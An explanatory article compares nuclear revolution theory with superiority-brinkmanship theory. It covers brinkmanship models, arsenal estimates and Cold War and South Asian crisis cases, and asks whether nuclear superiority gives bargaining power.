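# Does Nuclear Superiority Give Bargaining Power? Nuclear Revolution Theory and Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory

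## What is the dispute, and which terms does it turn on?

Nuclear revolution theory and superiority-brinkmanship theory are rival theories in international relations about what decides a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. According to nuclear revolution theory, once each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, extra weapons bring no bargaining power, and the side that cares more about the issue tends to get its way. According to superiority-brinkmanship theory, the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one, so a larger or better arsenal helps a state prevail.

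Nuclear revolution theory, the older of the two, dates back to November 1945, when the economist Jacob Viner suggested that leaders and peoples might become determined to avoid war if everyone knew it might bring nuclear strikes. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on four recent books about the theory, recounts how Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and others developed it fully late in the Cold War. The "revolution" is the claim that nuclear weapons made military victory between nuclear-armed states impossible, so that having stronger forces no longer helps a state get what it wants.

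Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, developed the rival theory in the 2010s. Its full name is the superiority-brinkmanship *synthesis* theory, because it keeps much of the older view. Kroenig agrees that nuclear-armed states settle disputes by running risks and that the stakes matter, but he adds that the balance of forces affects how much risk each side will bear. The dispute matters for deciding what forces to build. If the nuclear revolution theorists are right, a state with a secure retaliatory force gains no leverage from enlarging it.

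### The terms

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Britain keeps a missile submarine on patrol at all times, which could still fire if an attacker destroyed every British base on land. The word "devastating" is vague. The historian Francis Gavin speaks of "unacceptable destruction", but that phrase also leaves unclear how many warheads have to get through. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two political scientists who doubt that nuclear weapons changed world politics as much as nuclear revolution theory implies, set the hard standard of a force that no conceivable disarming strike could eliminate.

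*Mutual vulnerability* is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability. The United States and Russia are the standard example. The condition depends on the two sides' forces, whether or not their governments accept it, so a government can deny it in speeches and spend heavily to escape it while still being vulnerable. Nuclear revolution theorists think that once two states are mutually vulnerable, neither can easily escape. Lieber and Press disagree, and so does Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who has studied American nuclear policy in the 1970s. They argue that the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack has risen and fallen over the decades, and Lieber and Press think that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are now reducing it.

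*Counterforce* is the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, though the same warhead can be used against either. Its usual purpose is *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to oneself. A state can limit damage by destroying missiles before they launch or by shooting them down in flight. Defences that a full salvo would overwhelm might cope with the smaller, less coordinated salvo left after a good counterforce strike, especially if the attacker has also wrecked the enemy's communications.

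*Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep a rival from acting, while *compellence* is a threat meant to make a rival act, stop acting or give something up. The United States practised deterrence when it warned the Soviet Union against seizing West Berlin. From Washington's point of view, John F. Kennedy practised compellence when he demanded in October 1962 that the Soviets take their missiles out of Cuba. But the two sides may classify the same act differently. The strategist Richard Betts wrote that one side's "innocent deterrent" can look to the other like a "pernicious compellent". Soviet leaders could say that the missiles were there to deter an American invasion of Cuba, in which case Kennedy was the one trying to change things.

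The distinction between deterring and compelling matters because bargaining power is worth most to a state that wants to change the status quo. Jervis thought that even long before 1945 the side defending the status quo had an advantage, because people tend to fight harder to keep what they have, and that mutual vulnerability increases this advantage. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the record of nuclear threats and concluded that both nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help a state to deter but not to compel.

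A *nuclear crisis* is a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states with a heightened chance of fighting. *Stakes* are what a state gains by winning the dispute and loses by conceding it. *Resolve* is the largest risk of nuclear war a state will run rather than concede, and *brinkmanship* is coercion by deliberately raising a shared risk of a war that neither side would choose. Both theories treat nuclear crises as contests in brinkmanship, but they disagree about what determines resolve. Nuclear revolution theorists hold that nuclear war would be about equally catastrophic for both states, so only a difference in stakes can make one more resolved than the other. Kroenig thinks the expected damage from war also differs between states, and that leaders notice the difference.

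### Four situations that "superiority" can describe or hide

*Nuclear superiority* is an advantage over a rival in the size or quality of nuclear forces, whether or not the rival can still retaliate. The term causes a lot of confusion because it covers very different bargaining positions. A state with 3,000 warheads facing a rival with 600 is superior whether it could destroy half of the 600 or all of them.

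A little arithmetic separates them. What a state has to fear is the number of warheads that land on it. Suppose that it strikes first, that the rival has N warheads, that the strike destroys a share k of them, and that defences stop a share d of the rest. Then the number that get through is

N × (1 − k) × (1 − d)

The figures below are invented for illustration, with N fixed at 600.

**Equal forces under mutual vulnerability.** Both sides have 600 warheads. The attacker destroys 40 per cent of the rival's force and has no effective defences, so the remaining 360 warheads land. Neither side is superior, so under both theories bargaining power depends on the stakes.

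**More weapons but full vulnerability.** The attacker now has 3,000 warheads to its rival's 600, but half of the rival's force is on submarines or mobile launchers that it cannot find. It destroys the other half, and 300 warheads land. Despite its five-to-one lead, the attacker's country is in ruins. Nuclear revolution theory is chiefly about this situation, since its distinctive claim is that such a lead gives no bargaining power. Kroenig's argument applies here only if the difference between 300 warheads and 360 would matter to leaders.

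Suppose the attacker has **a partial ability to limit damage**. It destroys 95 per cent of the rival's force, and its interceptors stop a fifth of what remains, so 24 warheads land. The attacker could still lose two dozen cities, but it would probably survive as a functioning state, which it would not after 300 warheads. Superiority-brinkmanship theory fits this case best, because the expected damage from war has fallen a long way but is still nowhere near zero. A nuclear revolution theorist can reply that no political gain could be worth the loss of 24 cities. On that reading, this case differs from the previous one only in its numbers. The two camps can therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the weaker state has a second-strike capability.

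A **disarming capability**, which some writers call nuclear primacy, is the ability to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces before they do damage. For example, if a strike destroys 99.5 per cent of a rival's warheads, leaving three, and interceptors stop 70 per cent of those, about one lands. The two states are then no longer mutually vulnerable, so nuclear revolution theory gives no reason to think superiority is useless. Superiority-brinkmanship theory implies that superiority gives the most leverage in this case. The weaker state might still not give way, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may prefer to use them.

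Destroying 99.5 per cent of the warheads instead of 95 per cent cuts the surviving force from 30 to 3. No state can rehearse such an attack, so a planner's estimate could easily be wrong by that much. A government may therefore believe it is in one of these situations when it is in another, and its rival may hold a different belief.

### The arsenals, and what limits them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table gives estimates for January 2026 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026). "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage for possible use, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

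| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

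These figures are estimates, and some are less certain than others. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the SIPRI chapter behind the table, puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that it was approximately 4,600. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, publishes its own count (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026), which has the same world totals but only 3,912 deployed warheads, SIPRI's figure for a year earlier. Kristensen and Korda work on both counts, so the matching totals are not independent confirmation.

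Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that Kristensen and Korda estimate are on high alert. Russia's stockpile is somewhat bigger than America's, but hardly anyone would call that meaningful superiority. The two countries are the clearest current case of roughly equal forces under mutual vulnerability. The American stockpile is about six times the size of China's, which grew from around 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and about sixty times the size of North Korea's.

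The ratios do not show which of the four situations a pair is in. Most Chinese warheads are stored apart from their missiles, which could matter more in a surprise attack than how many warheads China has. A handful of warheads on a submarine that nobody can find may be more useful to a state than hundreds in a depot at a known location. The table therefore leaves open whether the American lead over China still leaves the United States fully vulnerable or gives it a partial ability to limit damage.

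No treaty now limits American or Russian strategic forces. New START, which held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (Nuclear Threat Initiative, NTI), expired in February 2026 after Washington did not answer a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). That month Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* does not treat this as a confirmed understanding. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks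 would begin (Kommersant, *Ryabkov*, 2026).

### What would count as evidence

A nuclear revolution theorist expects the side with more at stake, usually the defender of the status quo, to prevail regardless of which side has more weapons. The theorist also expects leaders' private papers to show that they dwelt on the horror of any nuclear exchange and paid little attention to which side would suffer more. Kroenig expects the superior side to win more often in crises where the stakes are comparable, and leaders to have weighed the nuclear balance when deciding how far to push. Clear evidence of either pattern should count heavily against the other theory.

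Applying the tests is harder because nobody can observe resolve directly. If we infer it from the result, reasoning that the Soviet Union must have cared less because it withdrew its missiles from Cuba, nuclear revolution theory becomes impossible to refute. A fair test requires judging the stakes from what was known before the crisis ended.

The term "superiority" has a similar problem. A study that counts whichever state has more warheads as superior treats a lead that would leave the attacker in ruins the same as one that might save most of its cities. The United States had a very large lead over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and if the Soviet force could not reliably survive a first strike then, a nuclear revolution theorist can fairly exclude that decade's crises. But this leaves far fewer cases, and supporters of the two theories will not agree on when the Soviet force became secure.

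Both superpowers kept competing for advantage long after that, whichever date one accepts. Green, quoted in *Just Like Yesterday?*, calls this a "massive anomaly" for nuclear revolution theory, since "the Cold War superpowers don't appear to have believed it". The competition is certainly a problem for the theory as a description of how governments behave, but it is weaker evidence about bargaining, because a government can pay for an advantage that never wins a concession from its rival.

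The selection effect is a distortion that arises because we observe only the crises that states chose to enter. Suppose superiority works so well that inferior states seldom challenge superior ones. The few that do will be those that care a great deal about the issue, and they will often win. Superior states would then do no better than inferior ones in the crises we observe, even though superiority had kept other disputes from becoming crises.

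## How can a state threaten a nuclear war it would not choose to fight?

Suppose the Soviet army had seized West Berlin in 1975, and the American president had threatened to launch nuclear missiles at Soviet cities unless it left. Carrying out the threat would have led to the destruction of American cities without winning back West Berlin. Soviet leaders could have worked this out too, so they would have had good reason to think he was bluffing. When two states can destroy each other, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, so a state will ignore its rival's threat to start one if it thinks the rival wants to survive.

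The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten to do something that might end in one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the other may give in to make it stop.

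A state can credibly threaten a small risk of nuclear war over stakes that would not justify a certain one. No president would give up New York to save West Berlin, but he might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing New York if he would otherwise be sure to lose West Berlin. His rival can believe that he would, so the risk puts pressure on both of them. The danger has to be partly outside the president's control, because if he decided at every point whether war would follow, everyone would expect him to stop in time. Schelling wrote that the uncertainty must come from "somewhere outside of the threatener's control", such as an accident, a false alarm or a local commander who panics. His favourite real example was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another country's aircraft, which might cause a collision that neither government wants.

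Since each step endangers both sides, the crisis becomes a competition in risk-taking, and the side that can tolerate less danger gives way. So far, the argument does not depend on the size of either side's arsenal, as long as both can destroy each other.

### The brinkmanship game

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models, mainly in the article *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) and the book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In the standard game, two states in a dispute take turns choosing whether to concede, which ends the crisis, or escalate. The first escalation carries a probability *f* of disaster, the second 2*f*, the third 3*f*, and so on. If disaster doesn't strike, the other state takes its turn. With *f* at 5 per cent, the first four escalations carry risks of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent.

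Winning the dispute is worth *w* to each state, conceding is worth *s*, and disaster is worth *d*, where *w* > *s* > *d*.

Now take a state whose turn it is, and suppose that its rival will give way if it escalates once more. Conceding gives it *s* for certain. Escalating at a risk *r* gives it disaster with probability *r* and victory with probability 1 − *r*, so it should escalate if

(1 − r)w + rd ≥ s

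Moving the terms around gives w − s ≥ r(w − d). The largest risk the state will run is therefore

R = (w − s) / (w − d)

This R is the state's resolve. The top of the fraction is the stakes, and the bottom is the gap between winning and disaster.

If winning is worth 10 to a state, conceding −10 and disaster −100, then R is 20/110, or about 18 per cent. Suppose conceding is worth −30 to a second state, perhaps because it would be giving up something it already holds and its allies would stop trusting it. Its R is 40/110, or about 36 per cent. The second state will run twice the risk because it has twice as much at stake, though it is no braver than the first and thinks nuclear war just as terrible.

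The percentages mean little, since the payoffs are invented and −100 is surely too mild for a nuclear war if backing down in a diplomatic dispute is −10. With disaster at −10,000, resolve falls to about 0.2 per cent for the first state and 0.4 per cent for the second. The second will still bear twice as much risk, but a crisis between them should end while the danger is very small. Anyone who thinks leaders have knowingly run a one-in-five risk of nuclear war over a third country has to explain why they valued the stakes so highly or feared the war so little.

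The two theories disagree about *d* in the formula. Nuclear revolution theorists treat it as roughly the same for both states, while Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) lets it differ.

### Why a crisis needs uncertainty

If each state knew the other's resolve exactly, there would be hardly any crises. Suppose one state, Challenger, has a resolve of 18 per cent and the other, Defender, has a resolve of 36 per cent. Challenger makes a demand. Defender can resist by taking the 5 per cent step, Challenger can answer with the 10 per cent step, Defender with the 15 per cent step, and so on.

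We can solve this by reasoning backwards. Challenger will never take the 20 per cent step, because that is above its limit. Defender knows this, so it would take the 15 per cent step, which wins the dispute. Challenger knows that too, so it would not take the 10 per cent step, because it would run that risk and still have to back down. It would therefore concede as soon as Defender took the 5 per cent step, and since it can foresee this, it never makes the demand. If we swap the two states' levels of resolve, Challenger makes the demand and Defender gives in at once, so in both cases neither state runs any risk.

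Yet in real crises both sides sometimes escalate. Powell's explanation is that each state knows its own resolve but can only guess at its rival's. Go back to Challenger after Defender has taken the 5 per cent step. Challenger can concede and get −10, or it can take the 10 per cent step and hope. If Defender then stands firm and takes the 15 per cent step, Challenger will concede, having been through that risk as well, which is worth 0.85 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−100) = −23.5 to it. Let *p* be the chance that Defender gives way instead. Escalating is then worth

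0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × [10p − 23.5(1 − p)]

This is better than −10 whenever *p* is above about 70 per cent. So a Challenger that is 80 per cent sure Defender is bluffing will escalate, and that is a sensible bet even if Defender turns out not to be bluffing.

Suppose Defender does take the 15 per cent step and Challenger backs down. The two have now lived through risks of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, which together make a 27 per cent chance of disaster. No single step went above Challenger's limit of 18 per cent, but the crisis as a whole did. At each turn a state weighs only the next risk, because it has already survived the earlier ones, so it can end up running a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

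The example also shows that R is an upper limit, because the formula assumes the rival is certain to give way after the next step. A state with any doubt about that will stop sooner.

The more resolute side doesn't always win, either. If Defender wrongly believes that Challenger would accept a 50 per cent risk, it will concede at once, although it could easily have outlasted Challenger. This makes nuclear revolution theory harder to test against history, because even if resolve decides crises as the theory says, the winner may only have looked more resolute.

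### Do leaders have to lose control?

In the game, when a state escalates, chance determines whether war follows. But somebody has to order a nuclear launch, and Pauly and McDermott base their argument in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) on this point. A mid-air collision, a false alarm or even the accidental explosion of a warhead leads to nuclear war only if a leader decides to start one, or if a state has set up a machine to retaliate automatically.

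This brings back the credibility problem. If both leaders are rational and both sides can retaliate, each leader should decline to launch after the accident, just as he would have before it. Accidents would then carry little danger of nuclear war and give neither side leverage. Powell had already argued in 1985 that when both sides' forces are invulnerable, limited attacks will stay limited as long as leaders are rational, so Schelling's threat "relies on a particular irrational act". He found that act so implausible that he thought the threat left nothing to chance.

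Pauly and McDermott agree that the threat relies on an irrational act, but they think such an act is quite plausible and that its plausibility makes the threat effective. They describe three sources of danger.

**Accidents.** During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as was standard during an alert. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. Neither event led to war, because leaders chose not to escalate. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps hurt, and then decides whether to climb back up.

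A leader in a nuclear crisis may lose self-control out of anger or humiliation. Angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people see more danger and take fewer risks. The desire for revenge also makes retaliation believable even when it would gain nothing. Officials have cited these emotions when making threats. During the Middle East war of 1973, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had become so angry that they wanted to send troops. In 1991 James Baker, the American secretary of state, warned Iraq that the American people would demand vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons.

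A state can threaten a nuclear war it would not choose to fight by taking steps that might lead others to start one. A commander may have authority to fire without asking, or one side in a limited war may cross a line that it did not know the other had drawn. John F. Kennedy accepted this kind of danger in October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when he wrote to NATO's supreme commander about possible military steps, including "selective nuclear attacks" to show resolve. He conceded in the same letter that "the Allies only partially control the timing and scale of nuclear weapons use".

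This explains the source of the danger better than a lottery does, and it fits the formula well enough. An angry leader underestimates *r*, and a humiliated one sees conceding as worse than it is, so both will run more risk than a calm leader would. The evidence is weaker than the argument. Much of it is historical episodes that Pauly and McDermott chose as illustrations, such as Alexander the Great's revenge on the city of Tyre, and psychological research on people who do not command nuclear weapons. Nobody can estimate from this evidence how likely a president is to launch in a rage.

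Psychology may also make brinkmanship less useful. Pauly and McDermott report that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. A leader who does so won't be very frightened by a risk of accidents, even one his rival created deliberately. A crisis could then be more dangerous than Schelling thought and give less leverage to the side that raised the danger.

### Do leaders raise the risk on purpose?

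Kennedy's letter suggests that some leaders at least plan to. The American alert during the Cuban crisis looks like another case. The United States raised its strategic forces to the alert level just below general war. General David Burchinal, then director of plans on the Air Staff, later said that such moves were signals the Soviets could see.

Richard Nixon's failed attempt in 1969 is the clearest case of a president deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war. Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, which he called his "madman theory". He told Kissinger to inform the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president was out of control, and he sent eighteen B-52s with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned and circled. Some of the danger was real, because two of the bombers flew so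 close together that a classified air force report called the operation unsafe. But the North Vietnamese were not impressed. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that American troops were going home, so Nixon's stick was getting smaller. Dobrynin concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. A state can evidently create a real risk and gain nothing from it if its rival doesn't notice the risk or thinks it is an act.

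Even if Nixon had convinced them that he was mad, it might not have helped. The game assumes that conceding ends the danger. A state has no reason to give way to a madman who may attack it anyway, so the threatener has to seem unpredictable during the crisis but reliable after it. Pauly and McDermott illustrate this difficulty with an example from 1757. The French general Montcalm, besieging the British at Fort William Henry, warned them that he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies if the siege went on. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. But as he had warned, Montcalm could not restrain his allies. The terms had deprived them of plunder, and they attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties.

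Sechser and Fuhrmann go further and write of a "brinkmanship myth". They argue that threats that leave something to chance are rare, because leaders in a crisis try hard to keep control. Pauly and McDermott answer that chance is present even when leaders try to exclude it. That is probably true, but it gives up the part of Schelling's theory in which leaders deliberately raise the risk. If the danger arises against both leaders' wishes, the crisis is a contest of endurance. Each side knows that every extra day is dangerous, and the side less willing to bear that danger gives way. The formula for resolve still applies to such a contest, though the risk no longer rises in the sequence *f*, 2*f*, 3*f*.

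The weaker claim, that fear of stumbling into war restrains nuclear-armed states, has wide support. *Just Like Yesterday?* points out that even recent books attacking nuclear revolution theory support this claim for states that are mutually vulnerable.

### Are all nuclear crises contests of this kind?

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in 2019 that nuclear crises follow several logics, though scholars had been looking for a single one. They sort crises into four types by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well the leaders can control escalation.

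| Type of crisis | Incentives for first use | Control over escalation | What mostly decides the outcome | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Conventional forces | Doklam, India and China, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces as the fighting escalates | Kargil, India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
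| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Nuclear forces | A future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

On this view, Schelling's theory describes only one of the four kinds of crisis. At Doklam, a remote border area, neither side's nuclear weapons were near the troops and both states had promised not to use them first, so there was little risk to manipulate. In the Kargil war, by contrast, the danger was that Pakistan might deliberately use nuclear weapons. India feared that crossing the line dividing Kashmir would provoke Pakistan to do so, and it kept its forces on its own side even though this meant more Indian casualties. Nuclear superiority could matter in a staircase or firestorm crisis and be nearly useless in the other two.

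Brendan Green and Austin Long accepted that crises differ but disputed how Bell and Macdonald had classified them. Much of the two pairs' exchange of letters, *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues 2019), is about Cuba. Bell and Macdonald had said that the United States had little military reason to strike first in 1962, but Green and Long reply that it had a strong one. In 1961 American officials had sketched an attack using bombers, which could get under Soviet air defences and were accurate enough for the unprotected Soviet targets of the time. Carl Kaysen, who helped to write the plan, later said that "we had a highly confident first strike". Green and Long add that two weeks before the crisis Kennedy thought it might be better to have a confrontation over Berlin soon, while the military balance still favoured the United States.

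Bell and Macdonald agree that the United States was superior, but they doubt that this gave it a usable advantage. Historians have found little sign that anyone acted on Kaysen's plan, and Kennedy was more sceptical about superiority during the crisis than before it. The military had briefed him to expect some Soviet weapons to hit the United States whatever he did. Bell and Macdonald's disagreement with Green and Long is mostly about how effective a first strike must be to give a usable advantage. Green and Long think the United States would still have had a reason to strike first if a number of its cities were left in ruins but the rest were saved. Bell and Macdonald set a higher threshold, though they don't require a perfect disarming strike.

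If Green and Long are right, even the standard example of brinkmanship was a mixed case that both resolve and the nuclear balance could have shaped. They distinguish three types of crisis, and the nuclear balance affects the outcome only where there are military reasons for a first strike. They hold that conventional forces cannot settle a nuclear crisis of any type, because a conventional victory lasts only as long as the loser chooses not to escalate. Bell and Macdonald object that this is true only because Green and Long assume that every state always has some political reason to use nuclear weapons first. The objection seems fair. At Doklam, for instance, it is hard to see what China could have gained by using nuclear weapons over a mountain road.

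Bell and Macdonald agree with Green and Long that the facts of a nuclear crisis are hard to interpret, and Green and Long think it is basically impossible to judge the balance of resolve in advance. Bell and Macdonald add in a footnote that the threshold probably moves with the stakes. A leader with more to lose by conceding may value a modest ability to limit damage that he would ignore in a lesser dispute.

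## Why does nuclear revolution theory hold that superiority is meaningless?

Nuclear revolution theorists hold that superiority gives a state a usable advantage only if it could destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons. The American strategist Bernard Brodie sketched the reasoning in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser developed it in full between 1979 and 1990, after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in number of weapons.

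### The argument in five steps

1. Neither side can prevent retaliation. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to deliver, so a state can scatter or hide them. An attacker has to find nearly all of them, while the defender needs only a few to survive.
2. Retaliation would cost the attacker more than it could gain from any dispute. Earlier wars were often devastating too, but mainly for the loser, because an army that beat its enemy also kept the enemy away from its own cities. Nuclear missiles can reach those cities whoever is winning on the battlefield. If neither side can protect itself in an all-out war, as Jervis put it, "no one could win".
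3. Extra weapons do not change this. Brodie imagined a state whose 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck its enemy's economy, and thought it would hardly matter if the enemy had 6,000. Waltz drew the same conclusion in a line that The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his work, quotes: a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".
4. Since neither side can win by being stronger, the dispute goes to the side that cares more about it. In the formula for resolve, *d* is so low for both states that only a difference in the stakes can separate them.
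5. The defender of the status quo usually cares more, so the status quo is easier to defend than to overturn.

Kroenig objects that the two states might not lose the same amount in a nuclear war. Nuclear revolution theorists answer that no leader would weigh fifty million deaths against a hundred million, since either would end the country as he knew it. This answer is a claim about how leaders think, so calculations about weapons can't prove it.

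The claim about the status quo has a problem when each side can see itself as the defender, as both could over Cuba. Brendan Green raises this objection in *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), a debate on his book that Mahnken introduces, citing Berlin during the Cold War and Taiwan today. If each side expects the other to give way, a crisis is more likely and its outcome is harder to predict.

### The condition everything rests on

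The argument applies only if both sides have a second-strike capability. Under Jervis's definition in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), quoted in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), this means neither side can launch a first strike "successful enough to prevent retaliation from the other". Waltz set a lower standard, calling comparisons of forces "irrelevant" as long as no state could launch a disarming attack "with high confidence". By his standard, a state with a small, vulnerable force can still deter a stronger one, because the attacker can't be sure of finding every weapon. Waltz therefore considered small arsenals sufficient, while Lieber and Press, who set a stricter standard, do not.

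In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), Jervis explicitly made an exception for a disarming first-strike capability, arguing that nothing else could remove the fear of devastation. Lieber and Press think a weak force can even harm its owner. *Just Like Yesterday?* recounts their argument that the small Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have drawn a massive strike once a war had begun.

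The theory is least clear about a state that could save much of its country but not all of it. Reviewing Green's book in Mahnken's roundtable, Jasen Castillo calls this condition "mutually assured retaliation". He doubts that it would give the stronger side much leverage, and cites Roger Molander, who used to say that a single weapon over Washington in working hours was probably deterrent enough. Green, by contrast, writes in a reply to Talmadge and colleagues that he would not be surprised if a typical great power were willing to accept millions of deaths, provided it survived the war as a functioning state and its rival did not.

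If Molander was right, superiority gives no leverage until it is almost perfect, whereas if Green is right, a state could gain leverage from a good but imperfect first strike. Many governments have accepted millions of deaths in long wars, but they seldom knew at the start how many people would die, and the deaths did not all come within a few hours. Green's precedents are therefore weaker than they first appear, though they are still evidence against the idea that no government would ever accept such losses.

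### Which parts describe states, and which advise them?

Nuclear revolution theorists drew many conclusions from the argument. Some describe how mutually vulnerable states will behave, while others tell them what to do.

| Conclusion | Description or advice | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually vulnerable states will be cautious and will not fight major wars with each other | Description | No major war so far, though the Correlates of War data set counts Kargil (1999) as a war |
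| They will have few crises, and the defender of the status quo will usually win | Description | The most dangerous superpower crises came in 1958–62, before the Soviet force was clearly secure |
| They have no need to race once their retaliation is secure | Advice, which some theorists also expected states to follow | The superpowers raced, while China kept a small force for decades |
| They should not spend money on counterforce or damage limitation | Advice | The United States bought both |
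| They can worry less about allies, strategic territory and the spread of nuclear weapons | Advice | The United States built a worldwide alliance system and worked hard to stop other states getting the bomb |

Nuclear revolution theorists knew that governments were ignoring their advice. Waltz, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), complained that scholars and policymakers had yet to grasp what nuclear weapons meant for strategy, and Jervis called his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. Jervis insisted that mutually assured destruction, the Cold War name for mutual vulnerability between the superpowers, was "a fact, not a policy", meaning that American cities were exposed whatever war plans the government made. Scott Sagan, another contributor to Mahnken's roundtable, concludes that Green tested the wrong thing, because the theory is about what made sense, and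 evidence that leaders rejected it cannot refute it.

George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar argument in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (2021). He writes that the theory implies that competition "should wane, not that it will". He accuses Green of attacking a straw man, since anyone who followed the news in the 1970s knew that nuclear weapons had not ended international rivalry.

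Green answers that advice also implies predictions. If the advice is right, a government that rejects it must be making a mistake or giving in to some pressure, and historians can look for evidence of either. Patients who ignore their doctors don't prove the doctors wrong, but if well-informed patients ignored the same advice for decades and gave reasons, we would want to know whether the doctors had overlooked something the patients valued.

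The theorists' own writings also go beyond advice in places. Jervis wrote in 1979 that a state need not respond if its rival acquired more than a second-strike capability, because this would not threaten the state's security. Glaser wrote in 1990 that nuclear weapons "essentially eliminate the security dilemma", the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Glaser has since clarified that a state should respond vigorously if a rival's weapons endanger its ability to retaliate. To protect that ability, nuclear revolution theorists generally wanted the United States to keep several kinds of nuclear force, so that a breakthrough against one would leave the others.

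### Does the peace support the theory?

The absence of great-power war is the theory's best evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because something else may have kept the peace. Mueller, a political scientist, argued in the 1980s that nuclear weapons neither created the basic stability of the postwar period nor seriously threatened it. Paul Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* reports that statistical studies that account for other causes of conflict give mixed results on whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less.

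The logic also has a gap, because if leaders had perfect control over their nuclear forces, each could fight a conventional war without much fear. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1958 that someone had called mutual deterrence "an umbrella under which small wars could be fought". He was sceptical, and so were Jervis and Glaser, who argued that no leader could be sure of keeping such a war small.

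Green objects that this makes peace depend on something irrational. If leaders might lose control in a war, the same irrationality should also threaten peace in normal times. Avey replies that the danger varies. It is low in peacetime, when most Chinese warheads, for example, are not mounted on missiles. It rises in a crisis, when a government moves its missiles out of their bases, arms them and discovers procedures it had never thought about. Leaders who see this happening become more careful.

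Avey uses Kargil to support this. The fighting took place in a remote area, India kept tight control of its weapons and both sides understood the red lines, so the danger of unintended nuclear use was low and a war broke out. The explanation also fits India's restraint, because Pakistan had delegated some control over its weapons, which made a wider war more dangerous. It is plausible, but Avey already knew the outcome of the one case he explains, and he calls his discussion provisional.

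### Why did the superpowers keep competing?

By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other as a functioning society in retaliation. Yet both kept buying more accurate missiles, and the United States put great effort into hunting Soviet submarines. Nuclear revolution theorists usually blamed this on domestic pressures, such as generals who wanted to be able to win, arms companies that wanted contracts, and members of Congress who wanted jobs in their districts. Perkovich recounts a story from Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory after the Cold War. Hecker used to tell his Russian counterparts that his real enemy had been Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, and one of them would reply that it had been the same for them.

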